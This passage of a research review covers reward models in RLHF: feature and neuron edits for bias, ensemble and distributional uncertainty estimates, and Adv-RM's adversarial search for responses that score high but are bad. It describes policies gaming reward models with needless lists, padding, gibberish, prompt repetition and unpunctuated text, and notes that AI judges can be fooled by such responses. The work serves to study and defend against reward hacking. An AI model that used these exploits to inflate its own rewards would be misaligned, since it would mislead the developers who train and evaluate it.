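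Even selected features can carry useful information. When the researchers applied the features found in the Skywork model to a related model from the Tulu project, Hard accuracy rose from 34% to 62%, but Normal accuracy fell from 74% to 63%. They did not train a policy with SteerRM.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* did test policies. Its method finds the individual neurons that best track length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt, then fixes them at their median values. This affects fewer than 2% of all neurons. The edited reward models labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained policies directly on those pairs. Pair accuracy was a poor guide to which reward model would train the better policy. Editing FsfairX slightly lowered its accuracy on the Hard split, from 49.8% to 49.0%, but the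 length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of the Llama policy trained on its labels rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model with the best accuracy on both reward-model benchmarks produced a policy with a 40.6% win rate, compared with 41.9% for the policy from an edited 2-billion-parameter model.

### Biases that resist a linear edit

Fein and colleagues sorted biases by whether removing a direction corrects them. This edit mostly corrects biases involving length, hedging and position, but it either fails to correct agreement with the user and sensitivity to a model's style or causes other damage in doing so. Because the classification is empirical, a different method might still correct a bias that this edit doesn't.

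The projection reduced length bias, which Huang and colleagues' curve had failed to do. Among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. These tests include best-of-N selection but not training a policy with the reward models.

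Hedging was a larger problem. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the edit, they preferred the hedged version of an answer when they would have chosen wrongly and the direct version when they would have chosen correctly.

Edits that change how a reward model treats stated confidence can easily go too far. Fein and colleagues appended a confidence level of low, medium or high to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred level correlated with correctness. For one Skywork model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but an edit 1.5 times as strong reduced it to 0.01. For another, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because that model had been using the same directions to match confidence to correctness.

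To test agreement with the user, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction could not reduce this error without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. The bias shares its direction with something useful, as in the two-dimensional example where the directions overlap.

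The sycophancy results for DIR and BiasReducer don't necessarily contradict this, because they concern different behaviours. DIR was tested on one fixed sentence, which a network can detect without knowing whether the user is right. BiasReducer reduced the sycophancy that a judge found in a policy's ordinary answers. Neither result shows that a reward model will favour the correct answer when a user insists on something false.

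Sensitivity to the style of particular language models is a subtler bias. Fein and colleagues correlated each response's reward with how much more typical the response was of one language model than of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. A policy could therefore gain reward by writing more like a favoured model. There is no simple feature to remove, because the signal is mixed with the content and probably has several sources that vary with the prompt.

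## Can a reward model report when its score should not be trusted?

Some biases, such as a preference for one language model's style, have no simple feature to isolate and remove. A reward model might still be safer to optimise against if each score came with an estimate of how wrong it could be. Training could then discount uncertain scores, whatever the source of the error.

### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

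A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match people's actual choices. Of the responses to which it gives an 80% chance of winning a comparison, 80% should win. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort test pairs into bins by predicted probability, then average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,a_m - p_m\,\big|$$

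Here $n_m$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of pairs, $p_m$ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and $a_m$ is the share of its pairs in which people made the predicted choice. Suppose one bin has 600 predictions that average 80% and are right 75% of the time, and another has 400 that average 60% and are right 60% of the time. The error is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

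A prediction near 50% can have two causes. People may be divided, as they might be over two good poems, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Or the reward model may have been trained on too few similar responses to learn what people prefer, as with a legal answer in Japanese when all its training pairs were casual chat in English. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and it is the only one of the two that collecting more labels reduces.

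An ordinary reward model's scores can reflect disagreement among annotators, but not a lack of data. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But a gap of 0.85 looks the same whether the model was trained on a thousand similar comparisons or none. Lack of data is the greater danger when a policy is optimised against the reward model, because training moves the policy towards responses that nobody has compared.

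### Why calibration on familiar pairs says little

A reward model can be well calibrated on average over one set of pairs and badly calibrated on another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models can be about equally accurate on familiar pairs and still disagree elsewhere. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. For summaries and for dialogue, the standard deviation of the 25 reward models' accuracies on held-out pairs was below one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning lowered the agreement between their rankings further. The experiment measured accuracy, but a calibration test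 on the same held-out pairs would not detect these disagreements either.

Optimisation also undermines calibration by selecting for errors. The highest-scoring response is more likely than others to be one that the reward model has overrated, even when all the responses are of a familiar kind. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between three responses, where the worst one has by far the noisiest score. In 1,000 simulated draws, a policy that followed the noisy scores did worse than random choice in 39% of cases, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also took into account how noisy each score was. The second policy was given the true noise levels, which a real reward model would have to estimate.

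### The spread of a prediction ensemble

The oldest estimate comes from training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_M$ of an ensemble:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{penalised}} = r_{\text{mean}} - k\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

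The plain mean ignores disagreement. The minimum protects against an error as long as at least one member avoids it. The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a penalty weight $k$. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead, which is in the same units as the score.

Suppose an ensemble gives response A a mean score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and response B a mean of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the ranking flips:

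| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.58 |

When the penalty uses the standard deviation, B wins at any weight above about 0.31. B may be the worse answer, but its score is less likely to be a fluke of one training run.

The spread of an ensemble's scores measures disagreement only if the members share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't give them. If one member scored every response to a prompt 5 points higher, the ensemble would appear to disagree about all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each pair summing to roughly zero. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and found that they gave widely different scores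 to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Some of such a spread may come from arbitrary constants rather than real disagreement.

#### What the 2023 experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label response pairs, flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs, and trained ensembles of five smaller proxy reward models. In best-of-N tests with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, they still found overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's mean score, but none when they used its minimum score or penalised variance between its members.

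Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did stop it, without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it gained considerably less gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues found less encouraging results. They compared pretraining ensembles, whose members came from different pretraining runs, with fine-tuning ensembles, whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N selection using their largest reward models (3 billion parameters) beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. Both ensembles simply averaged their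 members' scores. Rules that penalised disagreement between members rarely did better than the mean, which suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging out errors and little from the uncertainty estimate.

Coste and colleagues introduced random errors by flipping labels, whereas the human preferences that Eisenstein and colleagues used for summaries and dialogue have systematic errors.

#### Errors that all members share

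Disagreement among an ensemble's members can't reveal a mistake they all make, and policies exploited such shared mistakes in three tasks. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the training responses and were equally common among the preferred and the rejected ones. A policy trained to summarize posts doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the post. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

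If all five members of an ensemble score a needless list at 2.5, the spread is zero and the list keeps its full score. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. The members of their own ensembles all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, even with different pretraining seeds. Merging the members by weight averaging would leave no disagreement to measure.

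### A confidence region on the last layer

An ensemble also has to run every member on every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, which needs only one reward model. AdvPO assumes that the body of the network extracts useful features from almost any text, and that errors come mainly from the reward head, which was trained on a limited set of preference pairs.

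The score is again $r = w \cdot h$, the reward head's weights applied to the internal representation, and the uncertainty is

$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{h^{\top} M^{-1} h}, \qquad M = \epsilon I + \sum_{j} h_j h_j^{\top}$$

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, $\epsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible, and $b$ sets the confidence level. Suppose $h$ has two components, all 99 training responses lie at (1, 0), and $\epsilon = 1$. Then $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response at (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of $0.1b$, while one at (0, 1) gets $b$, ten times as much. The derivation of the bound assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real reward models the bound is a heuristic.

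AdvPO could subtract $U$ from each score, but it makes a less severe correction. It imagines an adversary who may choose any reward head within the confidence region, and trains the policy to do well under the worst choice:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\|w - \hat w\|_M \le b}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w\cdot h(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{ref}}}[w\cdot h(x,y_{\text{ref}})] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

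Here $\hat w$ is the trained head, $\|\cdot\|_M$ is a distance that counts errors more heavily in directions with plenty of data, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an acceptable reference answer. The inner minimum has an exact solution, which subtracts $b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}$, where $g$ is the average representation of the policy's responses minus that of the reference answers. This penalty is less severe than penalizing each response separately, because the adversary must use one head for all of them. If two responses are unusual in opposite directions, a head that overrates one will underrate the other, and the errors cancel.

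In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, $U$ rose during training as the gap between the proxy score and the gold score grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, similar in total size, failed to track this gap on Reddit summaries. But both the gap and $U$ tend to rise as training proceeds, so their rising together doesn't prove that $U$ can identify the bad responses within one batch.

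GPT-4 and human annotators together compared policies trained on real preferences. On summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO 75% to 18%. It beat PPO with the same reference answers by only 55% to 39%, so much of the gain came from the references. On a noisier dialogue dataset, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, lost 20% and tied the rest.

The method also depends heavily on the representation. If the network maps a nonsensical response to nearly the same $h$ as a familiar good one, $U$ will be small, and no reward head can separate the two.

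### A distribution in place of a score

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a network to output a range of plausible rewards. Their model, PURM, has one head for the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution and another for the logarithm of its standard deviation $\sigma$. It learns both from ordinary preference pairs by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over all the rewards that the two distributions allow:

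$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int \sigma_{\text{log}}(z)\;\mathcal{N}\big(z;\;\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\big)\,dz$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{log}}$ is the logistic function, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density with the given mean and variance. If the means differ by 2 points with no spread, the formula gives the response with the higher mean an 88% chance of winning. With a combined standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 77%. The spread raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.26 when the prediction is right and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.49 when the prediction is wrong. Training therefore widens the distributions where the reward model tends to make mistakes and narrows them where it doesn't.

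Sun and colleagues don't use $\sigma$ directly as the uncertainty. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2/V}\;\cdot\; e^{-\Delta^2/(4V)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two means and $V$ is the sum of the two variances. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. The uncertainty $u$ of a response is its average overlap with responses from earlier in training, and the policy receives the reward $\mu - k\,u$.

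In tests, $u$ rose as the researchers reversed more of the training labels, peaked when about half were reversed, and fell again as the reversed preference became consistent, as a measure of label disagreement should. $u$ was also higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for familiar chat, although the loss does not explicitly tie $\sigma$ to a shortage of data.

With PURM, a 3-billion-parameter policy kept improving for 960 steps and reached a 54.7% win rate against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a standard reward model, the policy peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. The best of three ensemble rules, which used the lowest score from five reward models, reached 50.3% after 896 steps and took five times as much compute to run. PURM delayed the policy's decline but did not prevent it.

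The overlap formula leaves room for reward hacking because a response with a spuriously high score avoids most of the penalty unless its own $\sigma$ is large. Suppose all the earlier responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the researchers' penalty weight of 10, a new response with the same distribution loses 10 points. A response with a mean of 4 loses only 1.4 points if its standard deviation is 1, because it overlaps much less with the others, and 5.2 points if its standard deviation is 3. Even so, penalising overlap led to better policies than penalising $\sigma$ itself.

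### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting intervals wide enough to contain the true value a chosen share of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models in a method called UARM. UARM learns from responses with numerical ratings rather than from preference pairs.

The reward model outputs a series of quantiles $q_0(x) \le q_1(x) \le \dots \le q_K(x)$, where $x$ now stands for a prompt together with a response. A tenth of ratings should fall below the 10% quantile, half below the median, and so on. For each quantile level $\tau$, training minimises the pinball loss, which depends on the rating minus the predicted quantile, $d$:

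$$\rho_\tau(d) = \tau\max(0,d) + (1-\tau)\max(0,-d)$$

For the 90% quantile, the loss function penalizes a guess that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best guess is the value that nine in ten ratings fall below. The median serves as the score.

A held-out calibration set then determines the width of the intervals. For each of its responses, the method finds the smallest number of neighbouring quantile gaps, taken where they are narrowest, that covers the actual rating. It sorts these numbers and takes the one at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$, where $N$ is the size of the calibration set and $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of misses. With 999 responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 900th smallest. If this number is $\hat m$, the interval for a new response is

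$$I(x) = \big(q_j(x),\; q_{j+\hat m}(x)\big]$$

with $j$ chosen to make the interval as short as possible. It contains the true rating at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee assumes that new responses are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, as if both came from the same source. A policy under training violates this assumption. Calibration also adjusts only one number, $\hat m$, for all responses, so an unfamiliar response gets a wide interval only if the quantile outputs happen to be far apart for that response. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals unreliable.

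The UARM experiments were all offline. On three datasets, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the scores explained. UARM's scores explained 54% on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 99% on PKU-SafeRLHF, in each case 2 to 3 percentage points more than the best alternative. These results show that UARM can sort familiar responses by reliability, which is much easier than recognising an exploit.

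### The methods under one protocol

Most of these studies tested their own method on their own data. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four kinds of estimate under one protocol: ensembles of small reward heads on a shared network, ensembles of lightweight adapters that modify the network's layers, dropout (random units switched off at scoring time), and a Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head resembles AdvPO's estimate, but its matrix comes from the differences between chosen and rejected responses:

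$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{h^{\top}H^{-1}h}, \qquad H = \epsilon I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (h^+ - h^-)(h^+ - h^-)^{\top}$$

This suits the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses. If both responses in every pair have a feature to the same degree, the data contain no information about how to reward it. Under AdvPO's matrix, that feature would still count as familiar.

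Each method turns its uncertainty estimate into an interval around the score. A verdict on a pair counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. In the worked example, intervals of one standard deviation run from 0.5 to 3.5 for A and from 1.4 to 1.8 for B. These overlap, so the verdict for A isn't confident. The study's ranking score rises with confident correct verdicts and falls with confident wrong ones. Calibration alone wouldn't be enough to rank the methods, because bounds that allow any probability from 0 to 1 are never wrong.

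The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting network and its size both mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network fixed improved greatly when it had already been trained as a reward model, whereas most earlier work had started from general-purpose language models. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

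In the detailed calibration tests, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1. The test pairs came from RewardBench, so they differed from the training data, but they were not the output of a policy trained to exploit the reward model. The study trained no policies by design, so its ranking may not predict which uncertainty estimate best prevents such exploitation.

### How large the penalty should be

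The penalty rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. They treat the reward for a response as a random variable and let an adversary shift its distribution towards lower values, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence of the shift. The worst case is an effective reward of

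$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of each unit of divergence. When $\lambda$ is very large, the adversary can do nothing and $\tilde r$ is the mean. When $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ becomes the lowest reward that any member gives. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula reduces exactly to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

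which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with a weight of $1/(2\lambda)$. Pessimism is a deliberate choice here. A parallel derivation without an adversary gives a plus sign, so that uncertainty raises the effective reward.

The scores from a real ensemble may not be close to normally distributed. For example, if eight of ten reward models give a response 3 points and two give it −1, the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

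| $\lambda$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −4.20 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the variance penalty is too lenient, because it gives too little weight to the two dissenting scores. At 0.2 it is far too harsh, and the penalized score falls well below the lowest score from any member.

Hahami and colleagues propose using the weight of the policy's KL penalty as $\lambda$, which would leave one fewer setting to tune. This doesn't fit well with the earlier experiments, because the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues would imply a variance penalty of 50, whereas a weight of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-N tests. A weight of 50 would take more than 100 points off response A in the worked example. Hahami and colleagues allow the two values to differ, and suggest that a tuned weight may be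 compensating for poor calibration. Small ensembles are also a poor basis for any such formula, because with five members the relative error of the estimated variance is about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, so nobody has tested its recommended weight on a policy.

### Uses other than subtraction

UARM does not change the score, but it changes how strongly each response influences training. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to one prompt and standardises their scores. Each standardised score, called an advantage, determines whether training makes that response more or less likely. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a wordy one full of bold type scores 20, and the mean of the four responses is 9. The wordy answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so training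 discourages the good answer.

UARM converts each interval's width into a noise variance $v_i$. It subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's scores, which leaves an estimate $s^2$ of the real variation, and computes

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the wordy answer and 1 for the other three. The variance of the scores is about 44, so $s^2$ is about 18. The wordy answer's advantage drops from +1.66 to about +0.40, which removes most of the incentive. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the formula still compares it with a mean that the wordy answer has inflated. A weighted mean would correct this.

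Banerjee and colleagues use the uncertainty to adjust the KL penalty. They multiply each response's penalty by the variance of its score, so the policy has to stay closer to its starting point where the reward models disagree. They trained 80 policies with this rule and 80 with ordinary PPO for each combination of policy and reward source. The final rewards varied less from run to run with the adjusted penalty, which makes training more predictable but not necessarily better on average.

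Uncertain cases can also go to a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that uses a reward model that needs little compute for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Sending uncertain comparisons worked better than sending the same number of random ones, both on reward-model benchmarks and in the policies trained with the system. The same rule could select responses for human annotators, which would add labels where the policy's responses are no longer like those in the reward model's training data.

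A small gap between two scores can signal doubt, but it often just means that the responses are about equally good, and a better judge can't add much. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used 500 prompts to test ways of choosing which quarter of the cases to refer to a more trusted judge. Choosing cases by the score gap captured 5% of the largest possible gain. Asking the first judge for a 95% confidence interval and referring the cases with the widest intervals captured 26%, and sampling its verdict several times did about as well.

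### Does disagreement point to bad responses?

Penalising uncertainty assumes that responses with uncertain scores tend to be worse than those scores suggest. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined how uncertainty relates to quality, using two reward models that differed only in their random seed and were trained on pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The correlation between uncertainty and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy, and −0.70 on adversarial responses from a policy trained to drive the two models' scores apart. The researchers conclude that high uncertainty is a useful warning, but that penalising it throughout training may mostly add noise.

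What the figures mean depends on the definition of uncertainty. The paper first defines it as the standard deviation of the scores, which for two reward models is proportional to $|r_1 - r_2|$. It then reuses the same symbol for

$$U = r_1 - k\,r_2$$

with $k$ tuned over 8, 10 and 12, and reports the correlations with that symbol. This quantity is mostly the second reward model's score with its sign reversed. With $k = 10$:

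| Case | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Plain gap | $r_1 - 10\,r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rate the response highly | 2 | 2 | 0 | −18 |
| Both rate it poorly | −2 | −2 | 0 | 18 |
| They disagree | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |

A response that both reward models score very low counts as almost as "uncertain" as one they disagree about. If the researchers used this definition, the −0.70 mainly shows that the second reward model gave lower scores to worse adversarial responses. That is useful because it means an exploit of one reward model didn't fully work on another, but it isn't evidence that disagreement by itself tracks quality. Even the plain gap between the two scores would depend largely on $r_2$ here, because the adversarial policy's objective was to keep $r_1$ high while pushing $r_2$ down.

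The correlation of −0.05 is harder to reconcile with the second definition. The second reward model learned to predict the gold reward, so its reversed score should have a clear negative correlation with the gold reward, unless the ordinary responses were too similar in quality to rank. A correlation this close to zero looks more like the result of a plain gap.

An uncertainty estimate can still be good when the correlation is near zero. It should track the size of the error, as Zhang and colleagues tested for AdvPO, and a reward model can be just as uncertain about excellent answers as about poor ones. But a near-zero correlation is a reason not to subtract the estimate from every score, because that would lower the scores of good answers about as much as those of bad ones. A penalty that applies only above a high threshold would fit these results better. It would still miss any response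 that both reward models overrate, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge in their use of disagreement.

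## How are high-scoring bad responses found?

Developers can also search for a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described an early version of this idea. They observed that a learning system keeps looking for ways to raise its reward, while the reward function stays fixed. They proposed making the reward function an agent that would look for cases that score high but that a human labels as bad. They added that this agent would have to be more powerful in some sense than the agent it checks.

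The difficulty is getting people to label the responses. A search can generate thousands, and a high score doesn't show which are bad, because good responses score high too. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper didn't implement its proposal, and that using human annotators this way would be expensive. The search methods published since 2025 differ mainly in how they identify bad responses without asking a person each time.

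### A second reward model as the judge

Adv-RM uses a second reward model in place of the human. Bukharin and colleagues train an ordinary Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters as an adversarial policy, to write responses that the target reward model scores high and the second one scores low. They first rescale both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Simply maximising the disagreement wouldn't be enough, because two reward models can disagree about how good an excellent response is. The adversarial policy is therefore rewarded with

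$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - 25 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Because the weight $\lambda$ is large (again 8, 10 or 12), the policy gains far more by lowering $r_2$ than by raising $r_1$. (The paper subtracts a constant that it sets to −25, which would add 25 points if read literally, but its text says that the second case must earn less than the first.)

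Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and $T(x) = 0.3$. A long answer with gibberish in the middle scores 1.0 on the target and −2.0 on the second model. It clears the threshold and earns 1.0 − 10 × (−2.0) = 21. Other responses to the prompt earn much less:

| Response | Target score | Second score | Adversarial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with gibberish inside | 1.0 | −2.0 | 21.0 |
| Good answer | 1.2 | 1.0 | −8.8 |
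| Pure nonsense | −2.0 | −2.5 | −27.0 |

Without the threshold, the nonsense would earn −2.0 + 25 = 23, more than the exploit, so the policy would learn to write text that neither model scores highly.

Once training ends, the researchers filter the responses that the policy generated during training. They keep a response only if it clears the threshold and its value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy. If ordinary responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 9, the exploit in the example has a z-score of 21/9, or about 2.3, and passes. About 2.5% of ordinary responses would meet the z-score condition if their values were normally distributed.

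### Success against a gold reward model

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the search on the two reward models from their uncertainty experiment, both trained on the gold model's labels. Under the strict standard, an attack succeeds if the target scores the response above the starting policy's average while the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. For Adv-RM, the researchers sampled four responses to each prompt and tested the one with the highest $r_1 - \lambda r_2$.

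| Method | Strict success, training prompts | Strict success, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 92.9% | 100% |
| Plain over-optimisation | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Synonym swaps | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |

Plain over-optimisation trains a policy on the target reward model alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Many of the policy's responses were still good answers with a quirk, such as too much formatting, so this is a slow way to collect clear failures.

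With the full method, strict success on the training prompts was 92.9%. It fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold. With equal weights, a response that scores 4 on one reward model and 2 on the other gets the same reward as one that scores 1 and −1, so training doesn't particularly push the policy toward bad responses.

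This setting suits the method well because, with those shared labels, a response that the second reward model scores very low will probably get a low gold score too. In practice, the second model may be much worse at predicting what people think of a response.

### Three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that were near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four annotators compared the adversarial responses with ordinary ones, judging 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models also judged responses to 128 prompts. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

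| Target | What the search found | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Responses that just repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges counted synonym swaps as successful in 13% to 20% of cases and plain over-optimisation in 18% to 24%. The samples are small. Adv-RM's two lower figures, 83% and 79%, have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, so the difference between them means little. Even a true success rate of 94% would produce 50 successes out of 50 about one time in twenty. The faults also differ in severity. A response without punctuation can still contain the right information, while one that repeats the prompt contains no answer.

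An 8-billion-parameter policy found exploits in a reward model more than forty times its size. But the 2016 condition was about the agent that the reward function checks. A more capable policy may find exploits that a small adversarial policy can't write, such as a convincing proof with a hidden mistake.

#### Why one AI judge reported 24%

With Llama 405B as the judge, the attack success rate for Llama-Nemotron 70B was 24%, far below the 83% found with human judges. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted an attack as failed if the AI judge's preference changed when the two responses were shown in the opposite order. The 24% figure doesn't separate these inconsistent verdicts from cases where the judge preferred the response containing gibberish.

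The rule can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge's figures for the other two targets were 99% and 82%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool AI judges too. This exploit seems well suited to fooling them, because a person who reaches a stretch of nonsense will notice it, while a language model may give it little weight in an otherwise competent answer. The target was also built on a Llama model, so it may share a weakness with the judge, although DeepSeek-R1 rated most of these attacks as successful.

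A developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that the 70-billion-parameter reward model resisted three-quarters of the attacks. Using an AI judge to confirm exploits is much cheaper than using people, but the judge can miss exploits that also fool it.

### Exploits that both reward models miss

The search misses bad responses that both reward models rate highly, as does a penalty on disagreement. The adversarial reward steers the policy away from these responses. If a needless list scores 2 on both models, its adversarial reward is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, so training makes the policy less likely to write it. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that combining several reward functions wouldn't stop behaviours that affect all of them in the same way. The lists and padded summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded are examples of such behaviours.

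A second model with different training data and a different base model should therefore expose more high-scoring bad responses than one that differs only in the order of its training data.

The exploits that Adv-RM found rarely worked on other reward models. Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks didn't transfer between the two Nemotron models. This suggests that developers need a new search for each reward model. But the method partly explains the result. When the researchers attacked the other two models, they used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the second model and rewarded responses that it scored low, so the exploits they found could hardly transfer to it. The weak transfer therefore isn't evidence that reward models share few weaknesses.

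### Rewriting pairs with a known ranking

Reward models do share weaknesses, as a test without a second reward model shows. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the better response better. The original labels therefore still apply, and nobody has to judge the altered pairs. The researchers tested ten leading reward models. These are some of the results for Skywork-Llama-8B:

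| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing | 91% | 75% |
| Swapping the answer formats in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
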